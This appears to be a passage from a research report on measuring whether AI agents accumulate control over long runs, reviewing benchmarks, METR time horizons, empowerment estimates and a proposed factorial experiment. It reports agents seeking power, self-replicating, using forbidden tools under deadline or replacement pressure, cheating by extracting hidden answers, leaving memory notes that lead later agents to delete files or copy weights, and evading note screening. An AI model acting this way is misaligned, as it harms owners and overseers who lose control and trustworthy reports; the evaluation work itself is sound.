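We can't determine from the clean runs which assumption is right, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. Chen and colleagues consider a constant error rate a useful starting assumption, but one that nobody has confirmed. In studies they review, coding agents show signs of strain before they fail, and their failures cluster at a particular stage of the run. But these are failures to complete the task, and power-seeking may follow a different pattern.

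*SysAdmin* provides some direct evidence. Azarm and colleagues found power-seeking in 1.0% of tasks that took an agent five turns or fewer, and in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20. At a constant risk per turn, 1.0% over five turns would become about 4% over 20, so the risk per turn may rise as an agent keeps going. But many of the short tasks probably took fewer than five turns, which would bring the constant-rate estimate closer to 8.7%. *SysAdmin* also treats the number of turns as a sign of difficulty, and an agent may misbehave because it is stuck rather than because it has been running for a long time. The increase was statistically significant within only some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose apparent power-seeking may partly be hallucination.

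In the same benchmark, Grok 4 Fast had an overall power-seeking score of zero across 400 tasks. The upper bound on the rate of power-seeking is 3/400, or 0.75% per task, which still allows a 53% chance of at least one case in 100 tasks. The uncertainty is larger than this bound suggests, because the 400 tasks were the same ten tasks repeated in the same order.

Grok 4 Fast also issued only 1,576 commands, about four per task. It gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns, and Azarm and colleagues say it never reached the state where other models began to cheat. Because it stopped so early, its record would be poor evidence of how a version trained to keep trying would behave.

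### How long do existing tests run?

The best-known early test of this kind is MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games from 2023. According to Sehwag and colleagues, it tests whether models adopt morally dubious tactics to achieve their goals. Its original results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models tested came out before agents could work alone for hours.

Newer tests give agents a computer or simulated tools. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) told agents to copy themselves, including the model's weights, to another device. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave agents an overloaded service to manage and counted how many copies of themselves the agents started. RepliBench (2025) tests agents' ability to replicate. A dash in the table marks a setting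 not covered by Sehwag and colleagues' description of MACHIAVELLI or Zhang and colleagues' description of RepliBench.

| Evaluation | Length of a run | Carried over | Reset | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI | One text-based game | – | – | Dubious tactics in pursuit of a goal |
| RepliBench | – | – | – | Success at replicating and at completing the task |
| Self-replication test by Pan and colleagues | Until the agent says it has finished or time runs out (two hours for the largest models) | Nothing between trials | The environment, before each of ten trials | A separate, running copy that responds to queries |
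| Agent Matrix test by Zhang and colleagues | One service-management task | Commands and their output, within a trial | Ten independent trials per setting | Copies started, and whether they exceed the number needed |
| PropensityBench, by Sehwag and colleagues | At most 156 interactions | The full history, within a scenario | Each scenario is separate | Whether the agent ever uses the forbidden tool |
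| SysAdmin, by Azarm and colleagues | Ten tasks of up to 25 turns each | The conversation and the machine, across all ten tasks | Each set of ten tasks is a separate run | Actions beyond what the task requires |

*SysAdmin* allows up to 250 turns, which at one turn a minute is just over four hours. It is the only test with a full row in the table that chains several tasks on one machine. In some runs, the researchers warned agents that they would be terminated if fewer than 70% of their tests passed. Claude Opus 4.6 often finished its current task and then went back to repair earlier ones it had failed, saying that it wanted to get above the threshold. A test that reset the machine after each task would have missed this behavior, because the model would have had no earlier work to repair.

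Azarm and colleagues think their runs may be too short for power-seeking to emerge. They recommend tests lasting days or weeks, in which control over the environment could build up into a strategic advantage.

PropensityBench can't show whether an agent accumulates control, because a run ends the first time the agent uses the forbidden tool. An agent that would exploit its new access for the next hundred steps gets the same result as one that would give it up immediately. Sehwag and colleagues increase the pressure on the agent rather than the length of the run, sending it messages about deadlines, lost revenue or its replacement. By the highest pressure level, models had used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average. A short test can therefore show that an agent is willing to misuse access, but not how much access it would end up with.

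The replication tests also stop early. Pan and colleagues judged 11 of 32 systems capable of copying themselves, but a trial counted as a success as soon as the copy was running and responsive. They point out that the copy could replicate again, but the test doesn't follow this longer process. Ten trials is also a small sample, so a system that failed all ten could still have a success rate of up to about 26%.

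Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring surplus control. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both replicated in all ten trials of the overloaded-service task, but Qwen started more copies than it needed every time and Claude never did. A test that scored only success would have given them the same result. The task also required agents to remove copies once demand fell, but the final milestone is reached when the load returns to a healthy level, and none of the scores measures whether agents removed the copies. Removing copies matters more for accumulated control than adding them, because it determines what the agent still holds afterwards.

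*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds an automated process that periodically scales down the deployed services during the run to reclaim resources. An agent may therefore have to deal with repeated losses instead of a single overload.

### What a 16-hour time horizon measures

METR's time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, so a horizon of 16 hours or more is not evidence that evaluators watched an agent for that long. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for example, Kwa and colleagues gave o3 a 50% time horizon of around 110 minutes because it had about an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert that long.

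To calculate the figure, researchers estimate how long people need for each task, fit a curve relating this time to the model's chance of success, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. The calculation doesn't include the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. At four times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes people 16 hours in four hours.

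The measure also has a ceiling. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Human experts had been timed on only five of those, and the times for the rest were estimates. In March, METR (2026) added that no task was longer than 30 hours. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A result near the ceiling is a kind of censored observation, because the collection lacks tasks long enough to find the model's limit.

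Adding harder tasks would let METR measure more capable agents without revealing much about accumulated control. METR starts six independent runs of each task and scores whether the agent succeeds, so what an agent gained in one run can't help it in another. METR also explains that 1,000 separate one-hour math problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could split them up. That is reasonable for measuring difficulty, but an agent that does 1,000 one-hour jobs on the same company's machines could collect credentials on every job, even if its time horizon were only an hour.

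### What longer tests cost

Long tests are expensive. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) evaluated seven models on 36 long research tasks, and running the models cost about $100,000, or roughly $400 per model per task.

To be 95% confident that the risk over a 500-hour deployment is below 5%, a developer would need about 3,650 clean runs of eight hours or 59 clean runs of 500 hours. Both options total more than 29,000 hours, so the long runs take almost no extra computing time. They also avoid the assumption that the risk per hour is constant. At $400 a run, 59 runs would cost $23,600 for one model on one task, and a 500-hour run could easily cost much more than $400.

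Calendar time is harder to reduce. A developer can start 59 runs at once, but each still takes three weeks. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model on its current tasks, partly because equipment fails and people have to check the results. A much longer evaluation might finish after the model's release, or after a newer model has replaced it.

Simulations can cover a long period in less real time. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated business in which their earlier decisions about things like pricing and products affect the situations they face later. But agents may do little even over a long simulated period. Agents running in Claude Code and Codex took fewer turns per simulated day and performed worse. An evaluation like this should therefore report the number of turns as well as simulated days.

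Testing the token example doesn't require a week-long run. An evaluator could run the first Monday's task, keep the machine, the memory and the token, move the simulated clock forward a week and then run the second Monday's task. These two short episodes would be enough to show whether the agent returns to the token. This method wouldn't suit behavior that requires many hours of the agent's own work.

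### Starting in the middle

For that kind of behavior, an evaluator can save the state of a long run and start short tests from it. For the agent that needs 20 hours of preparation and then has a 0.1% chance per hour of taking a credential, 100 eight-hour tests from a state saved at hour 20 have a 55% chance of showing the behavior. With the same 800 hours of testing, the chance was zero for eight-hour tests from a fresh start and 47% for eight runs of 100 hours.

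The saved state should include the context, the memory and the environment, with its credentials and running processes. Leaving out the context could hide problems like the inherited goal drift that Menon and colleagues found.

A test that starts in the middle of a run measures the risk once an agent has reached that point. To estimate the risk of a whole deployment, the evaluator also has to know how often runs get there. If 5% of long runs end up with a production credential, and the agent misuses it in 40% of tests started from that state, this route contributes a risk of 2%. Tests from the middle reduce the need for long observation, but the evaluator still has to watch long runs to get the 5% figure.

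OpenAI used a practical version of this approach when it replayed cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved. But the model may not repeat the same action in a replay, because its behavior is partly random and OpenAI can't reconstruct the environment perfectly. One replay without the bad action is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard works. If the bad action recurs in half of replays when there is no safeguard, five replays in a row would avoid it by chance about 3% of the time, even if the safeguard had no effect.

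OpenAI also reports that improving the model's results on the evaluations it built from these failures led to safer behavior in actual use. This is the most encouraging evidence for building tests from earlier runs, although OpenAI gives no figures.

Tests built from incidents cover only the failures that somebody noticed. Evaluators could also save states at regular intervals during ordinary runs, including those that seemed to go well, and might then find problems nobody had suspected. But a developer whose longest run so far lasted a week would still have no saved states from beyond that point.

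## When do evaluations overstate control, and how can the causes be separated?

Long evaluations, and short tests that start from the saved state of a long run, give agents more chances to reveal accumulated control. They can also make an agent look more powerful, or more eager for power, than it is.

### Long runs have bigger totals

Suppose an agent picks up a credential it doesn't need once every 50 hours on average, and its behavior never changes. It collects an average of 0.2 unneeded credentials in a 10-hour run and 10 in a 500-hour run. The rate is 0.02 per hour in both cases, but someone who saw only the totals might think the agent took unneeded credentials more often as it ran.

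Repeating a test similarly affects pass@k, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts.

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) use a count of this kind in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They tested whether an agent with a misaligned goal could leave notes that led a later agent to carry out the goal. When the first agent's prompt described only its values, the later agent did so in 18% of runs. If each run independently had an 18% chance of success, at least one run in a set of eight would succeed about 80% of the time.

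Das and colleagues count a model as succeeding in a scenario if any of its eight runs succeeded, because they want to know what is possible. This measure makes one defense they tested, in which another model screens each note before it enters the memory, look much weaker than counting individual runs does. With a prompt that stated the goal outright, screening reduced the share of successful runs from 58% to 27%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 16.3 to 12.3 out of 20 per model.

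Dividing the amount of access an agent acquires by the hours it runs adjusts for run length, but the resulting rate can mislead if agents acquire most of their access early. An agent that collects five credentials during setup and none afterwards has a rate of 0.5 per hour in a 10-hour run and 0.01 in a 500-hour run. Evaluators can check whether behavior changes during a run by comparing equal blocks of it, such as the first and last 50 hours, provided the work in them is similar.

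### Leftovers from earlier runs

In one of Das and colleagues' scenarios, an agent aimed to delete a folder containing the only copy of a team's operating instructions, but had read-only tools. It wrote a note about the folder in its persistent memory. A second agent, running on the same model with an ordinary prompt, then received an unrelated request to save code changes. It read the note and deleted the folder.

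An evaluator who watched only the second session would conclude that this model deletes folders for no good reason. Das and colleagues therefore reran every scenario with an ordinary prompt in both sessions. In these runs, no agent pursued the misaligned goal.

The source of a note can matter as much as the model that reads it. In a scenario whose goal was to copy the model's weights to an outside server, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on the goal in one of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in five of eight when GPT-5 Mini had written it. Notes can also last. In five of eight tests where other work kept adding to the memory, the original note was still almost fully effective after 100 unrelated sessions.

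Leftover information can also come from the test's designers. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench, a project's saved history could contain the fix that the agent was supposed to write. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that people could later assess how this loophole had affected the leaderboard because SWE-bench had published logs of the runs.

Comparing inventories from the start and end of the run wouldn't show whether the note led the agent to delete the folder, because the note was on the starting list and the deletion was new. To find out, the evaluator needs to rerun the same agent on the same task without the leftovers. If the agent deletes the folder only when it has the note, the note was necessary. The model's tendency to follow the note was also necessary, so an owner could reduce the risk by clearing the memory or changing the model.

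### Having access, trying it and using it

Suppose an agent finishes a month of work with 40 valid credentials. It has used three of them, one for something outside its tasks. An owner deciding what to revoke should review all 40, but it would be wrong to report that the agent "took control of 40 systems". If the agent came across all 40 during its normal work, the count is also weak evidence about its goals.

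Counting attempts can inflate the figures in a similar way. Das and colleagues tested the second agent with and without a suitable opportunity to carry out the inherited goal. Without one, the agent might lack permission, or the occasion for the action might never arise. The agent tried the action in 72% of replays with the opportunity and in 32% without it. An attempt is evidence of what an agent is inclined to do, but an attempt that the system blocks gives the agent no control. The harmful tools in this study didn't work in any case. They only recorded the call and changed some local data, which was enough for the researchers' question.

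An agent's own reports can also inflate measurements of control. Anthropic points out that an agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. Similarly, an evaluator who finds "I now have administrator access" in a log should test whether the account has that access.

### When there is little else to do

PropensityBench gives an agent a safe tool and a forbidden one, either of which would complete the task. The safe tool then fails, so the agent has to keep trying it or switch to the forbidden one. Sehwag and colleagues chose this design to separate willingness from ability, since if an agent switches, the reason can't be that the forbidden tool was better at the job.

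A test with only two options can make aimless behavior look like power-seeking. An agent that picks at random between a safe tool and a forbidden tool, with equal probability, 12 times in a row has a 99.98% chance of using the forbidden one at least once. If the agent can also stop and report the problem, and picks each of the three options with equal probability, the chance falls to about 50%.

Das and colleagues' prompts also steer their agents. For each model and scenario, an automated search looked for a prompt that would produce the behavior, and the researchers then ran the best one eight times. Even the prompts that describe only values can come close to instructions. A separate model had checked that these prompts didn't tell the agent to store its goal, but one of them reads, "You keep working notes on what an environment permits", which all but suggests leaving a note. The 18% is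 therefore good evidence that agents can pass on goals this way, but not of how often they would. Das and colleagues say they had to induce these goals because current models don't generally pursue them.

Anthropic recommends testing cases where a behavior should occur alongside cases where it shouldn't. To test control, an evaluator could give the same agent three tasks: one it can complete with the access it has, one that requires it to ask for more, and one that is impossible and that it should report as impossible. An agent that takes extra access in all three is much more worrying than one that does so only when every permitted route fails. To estimate the risk in ordinary work from a forced-choice test, we also need to know how often ordinary work forces that choice.

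### When variety looks like control

Empowerment estimates can be too high even though they don't depend on a list of forbidden tools. Song and colleagues report two such cases for EELMA, which estimates effective empowerment from the text an agent reads and the actions it takes.

The first occurred on WebArena's copy of Reddit. Qwen2.5-32B performed poorly on the tasks there, but its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. It left the test site in 43 of 106 runs (40.6%), more than twice as often as any other model. Over half of its outside visits were to the real Reddit, and about a fifth were to blank pages. EELMA counted these departures as influence because the agent's choices strongly affected which page it saw next.

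Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", though they also say the model often seemed to confuse the copy with the real site. The score overstates the agent's ability to do its tasks. But an agent that gets out of a test site has gained real access, so someone checking whether the test was secure should treat the 43 runs as a finding in themselves.

The second case is a clearer error. In τ-bench, agents handle customer-service requests by calling tools. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5. On airline tasks, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and discounted reward ranked the models in the same order. On retail tasks, of which the models completed only 3–7%, the smaller models had higher empowerment scores. They made many different invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages.

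Errors raise the score because their messages reveal which call the agent made. Suppose an agent makes eight different invalid calls equally often, and each returns its own error message. The call and the message then share log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, even though the shop's database hasn't changed. An agent that always makes the one correct call scores zero, because its action never varies.

Estimating empowerment from the database's contents instead of the on-screen text would remove this error. This requires database access, which evaluators usually have in a test environment but often lack elsewhere. Checking the success rate also helps, since Song and colleagues found the empowerment measure least informative when every model failed nearly every task.

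### A remembered coin toss

A further problem follows from the definition of effective empowerment. Song and colleagues don't discuss it, and the argument here is this report's own.

Before each run, someone tosses a fair coin and saves the result in the agent's memory. The environment contains no record of the result. On the first page the agent visits, it types "red" into a scratch box if the coin landed heads and "blue" if it landed tails. Nothing reads the box, which clears itself at once. On a later page, the agent deletes a folder if the coin landed heads and leaves it alone otherwise.

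Now calculate how much the typed word reveals about whether the folder is gone at the end. If the agent typed "red", the folder is certainly gone. Without knowing the word, we would give this a probability of one half. The log ratio from the definition is therefore

log₂ [ P(gone | s, "red") / P(gone | s) ] = log₂ (1 / 0.5) = 1 bit

The score is also 1 bit for "blue" and a folder that survives, so deleting the folder and leaving it score the same, and the average is 1 bit. But the word had no effect on the outcome. If the agent had typed "blue" after heads, it would still have deleted the folder. The word and the outcome are correlated only because the coin determined both.

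The definition allows this because it compares actions taken in the same environment state, but treats the agent's memory, which is in its prompt, as part of the policy rather than the state. If memories differ between runs, they can link an early action to a later outcome that it didn't cause. Discounting reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If the folder changes six steps after the agent types the word, a discount factor of 0.9 lowers the word's score from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, but the correct score is zero.

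An evaluator could try to fix this by comparing only runs with the same memory. In the runs where the coin landed heads, the agent always types "red" and deletes the folder, and the folder always disappears. Typing "red" therefore scores zero, as intended, but so does the deletion, because neither action varies across these runs.

Randomising the action works better. The evaluator saves the run just before the agent acts, chooses the action with a new coin toss, and lets the run continue. A random choice to delete or leave the folder still determines whether it survives, but a randomly chosen word carries no information about the folder.

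| | Typing the word | Deleting or leaving the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Definition as it stands | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Comparing only runs with the same memory | 0 | 0 |
| Randomising the action | 0 | 1 bit |

The table assumes that the agent gets only one chance to delete the folder. An agent whose goal is to delete it might do so one step after the evaluator forces it not to, and randomising a single action would then understate its control. Forcing random actions can also do damage, so evaluators should do it in a copy of the environment.

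The same thing could happen in ordinary evaluations, with the agent's goal in place of the coin. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals to vary their behavior and deliberately left the goals out of the calculation. An agent's goal affects both what it does now and where it ends up, so some of the measured empowerment may reflect the goal rather than the effect of each action. EELMA's agreement with direct counting in the games doesn't rule this out, because the counts use the same definition.

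Nobody has measured how large the error is. The error matters most when comparing agents with different amounts of memory, since a longer memory can link actions and outcomes that are further apart. An experiment could then find that memory increases empowerment even if the agent's actions have no more effect than they would with less memory.

### Three scores for one model

Even with good measurements, the result of a long evaluation can depend on how the evaluator scores a few kinds of behavior. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

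| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behavior is identical in all three rows, but the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards the five attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon is especially sensitive to this choice because it depends on the longest tasks, of which METR has few. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

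METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believes, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol is not significantly more capable than other leading models.

None of the three rules is suitable for measuring control. An agent that breaks into hidden files to find an answer has gained access it wasn't supposed to have. METR's standard rule scores this the same as an honest failure, while the most generous rule scores it the same as an honest solution. An evaluation of control should count such events separately and record what the agent accessed and whether it could still access it afterwards.

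### An experiment with four factors

Most of the studies so far changed one factor at a time or let several change together. A factorial experiment tests every combination of settings, so it can measure the effect of each factor and whether one factor changes the effect of another. The proposed experiment would use a single model and vary four factors.

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
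|---|---|---|
| Context length | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Persistent memory | Off | On |
| Run length | 20 episodes of 50 steps | 2 episodes of 500 steps |
| Environment between episodes | Restored | Kept |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. In each, the agent works through the same 100 small jobs on a company's machine and takes 1,000 steps in total, so longer episodes don't give it more total time to collect things. Every episode starts with a fresh context, and the agent always knows how much work the episode contains. Some jobs require the agent to find or request access. The machine also contains credentials that no job requires, for services that the evaluator runs and can check.

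Memory and the environment have to be separate factors because agents can use one in place of the other. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool and let files persist instead, the first agent wrote its goal to a file in 74% of sessions. The later agent then carried out the goal in 11% of runs, compared with 71% when only memory persisted. The main obstacle was that the later agent had to find and open the file, whereas memory loads automatically. They also reused prompts they had optimized for the memory version, so 11% may be too low for agents set up to use files. They didn't test memory and files together, so we can't tell whether the two reinforce each other.

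Everything else has to stay the same, including the starting permissions, the harness and the computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-percentage-point difference on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark between the setups with the most and fewest resources. The evaluator should also run the combinations in random order, so that a change to the model's servers halfway through doesn't affect only one setting.

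The experiment needs four outcomes:

- The access that still works at the end. The evaluator tests every credential, permission and standing process on the final inventory and subtracts what the agent had at the start.
- The part of this access that goes beyond what the jobs required, judged against a list written before the runs.
- The number of unneeded items the agent gains per hour, counting the hours of runs in which it gained none. Some settings may make the agent slower, so the rate per step is useful as well.
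- What remains after each reset. The evaluator makes several copies of the final state and clears the context in one, the memory in another, the environment in a third, and all three in a fourth. A new instance of the agent then gets a small job in each copy, and the evaluator records what it can still reach and what it actually uses.

The following results for the second outcome are invented. Each number is the average count of unneeded items that still work at the end, across both context lengths and both run lengths.

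| Invented results | Environment restored | Environment kept |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 1 | 4 |
| Memory on | 3 | 12 |

The main effect of a factor is the average change when its setting is switched. Memory raises the count by 2 when the environment is restored and by 8 when it is kept, so its main effect is 5. Keeping the environment raises the count by 3 without memory and by 9 with it, for a main effect of 6.

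Memory adds 2 to the count without a persistent environment and 8 with one, so the two factors interact when effects are measured as differences. Someone who tested each factor separately, starting from the top-left cell, would find that memory adds 2 and a persistent environment adds 3, and would predict a total of 6 with both. The table shows 12, plausibly because the agent can use its notes to recall what its leftover files and accounts are for. But memory triples the count in both columns, so an analyst working with ratios would report no interaction. It is therefore best to publish the count for every combination.

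The design itself makes some interactions likely. If each step adds about 1,000 tokens, a 50-step episode fits into either context, so context length could affect only the 500-step episodes. Runs with short episodes also restore the environment 19 times, compared with once for runs with long episodes.

With 30 repetitions of each combination, the experiment would take 480 runs of 1,000 steps. Every run helps estimate every main effect, since 240 runs have each setting. Interactions are harder to detect, because measuring the gap between the 2 and the 8 as precisely as a main effect would take four times as many runs.

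The result would apply only to one model, one harness and one set of jobs. It also couldn't show whether an agent wanted the extra access. To test that, the evaluator could add a version in which the credentials give no useful access and the agent knows it.

### What the Always-On Evaluation Protocol measures

Part of the record-keeping for such an experiment already exists. Ding and colleagues propose the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, which tests whether an agent's memory system keeps track of who may do what as circumstances change. The system receives events one at a time. For example, a user saves a billing address, the system restarts and receives the same event again, a colleague proposes a different address, and the owner asks for deletion.

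Each event includes details that ordinary notes leave out, such as its source, how far to trust that source, and a number that goes up whenever permissions change. The evaluator uses this number to check whether an action relied on a permission that someone had already withdrawn. At the end, the evaluator asks neutral questions, reconstructs what the system has stored, and applies fixed rules. It doesn't use a language model as a judge or rely on the system's account of its own behavior.

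The protocol scores duties, such as blocking an action whose permission has lapsed, separately from leaks, such as revealing a deleted address. Ding and colleagues separate them because a system that stores nothing can't leak anything. Their pilot, which used nine patterns of events, showed why the separation matters.

| System | Duties met, out of 15 | Leak checks passed, out of 41 | All checks, out of 92 |
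|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 | 92 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 | 77 |
| Three systems that store the full text of events | 7 each | 40 each | 83 each |
| Imitation of Mem0, which extracts facts from events | 4 | 38 | 77 |
| Mem0 itself, in a local setup | 3 | 36 | 73 |

If all 92 checks were judged together, the system with no memory would tie with the imitation of Mem0 (a memory package for agents) and beat Mem0 itself.

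The three systems that stored full text retrieved it in different ways but failed at the same tasks. They could report whether someone had deleted a value, but they couldn't report the current permissions after a change, block an action that relied on old permissions, point out a conflict or record a reversal. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter model that read the stored text with an 8-billion-parameter one didn't help, though these sizes are very close by current standards.

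The reference program follows the same rules that the protocol checks, so its perfect score shows only that a system can meet all the duties. Ding and colleagues didn't try adding permission numbers, deletion records and trust labels to a system like Mem0. Without that test, they say, we can't tell whether extracting facts destroys the necessary information or whether these setups never recorded it.

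The protocol doesn't measure how much control an agent accumulates. In most of the pilot, the researchers wrote the events themselves, so the memory system could not search for credentials. In a small extra test, an agent running on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B chose its own steps and completed three tasks, but the researchers checked how the memory systems handled a planted instruction and did not measure what access the agent gained.

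In the four-factor experiment, the protocol's permission numbers and source records would help the evaluator establish what access the agent was still authorised to have at the end. The evaluator would still have to count that access and test whether it works. Ding and colleagues' checks also cover whether a system records a reversal, but not how long the reversal takes or whether it undoes effects outside the memory.
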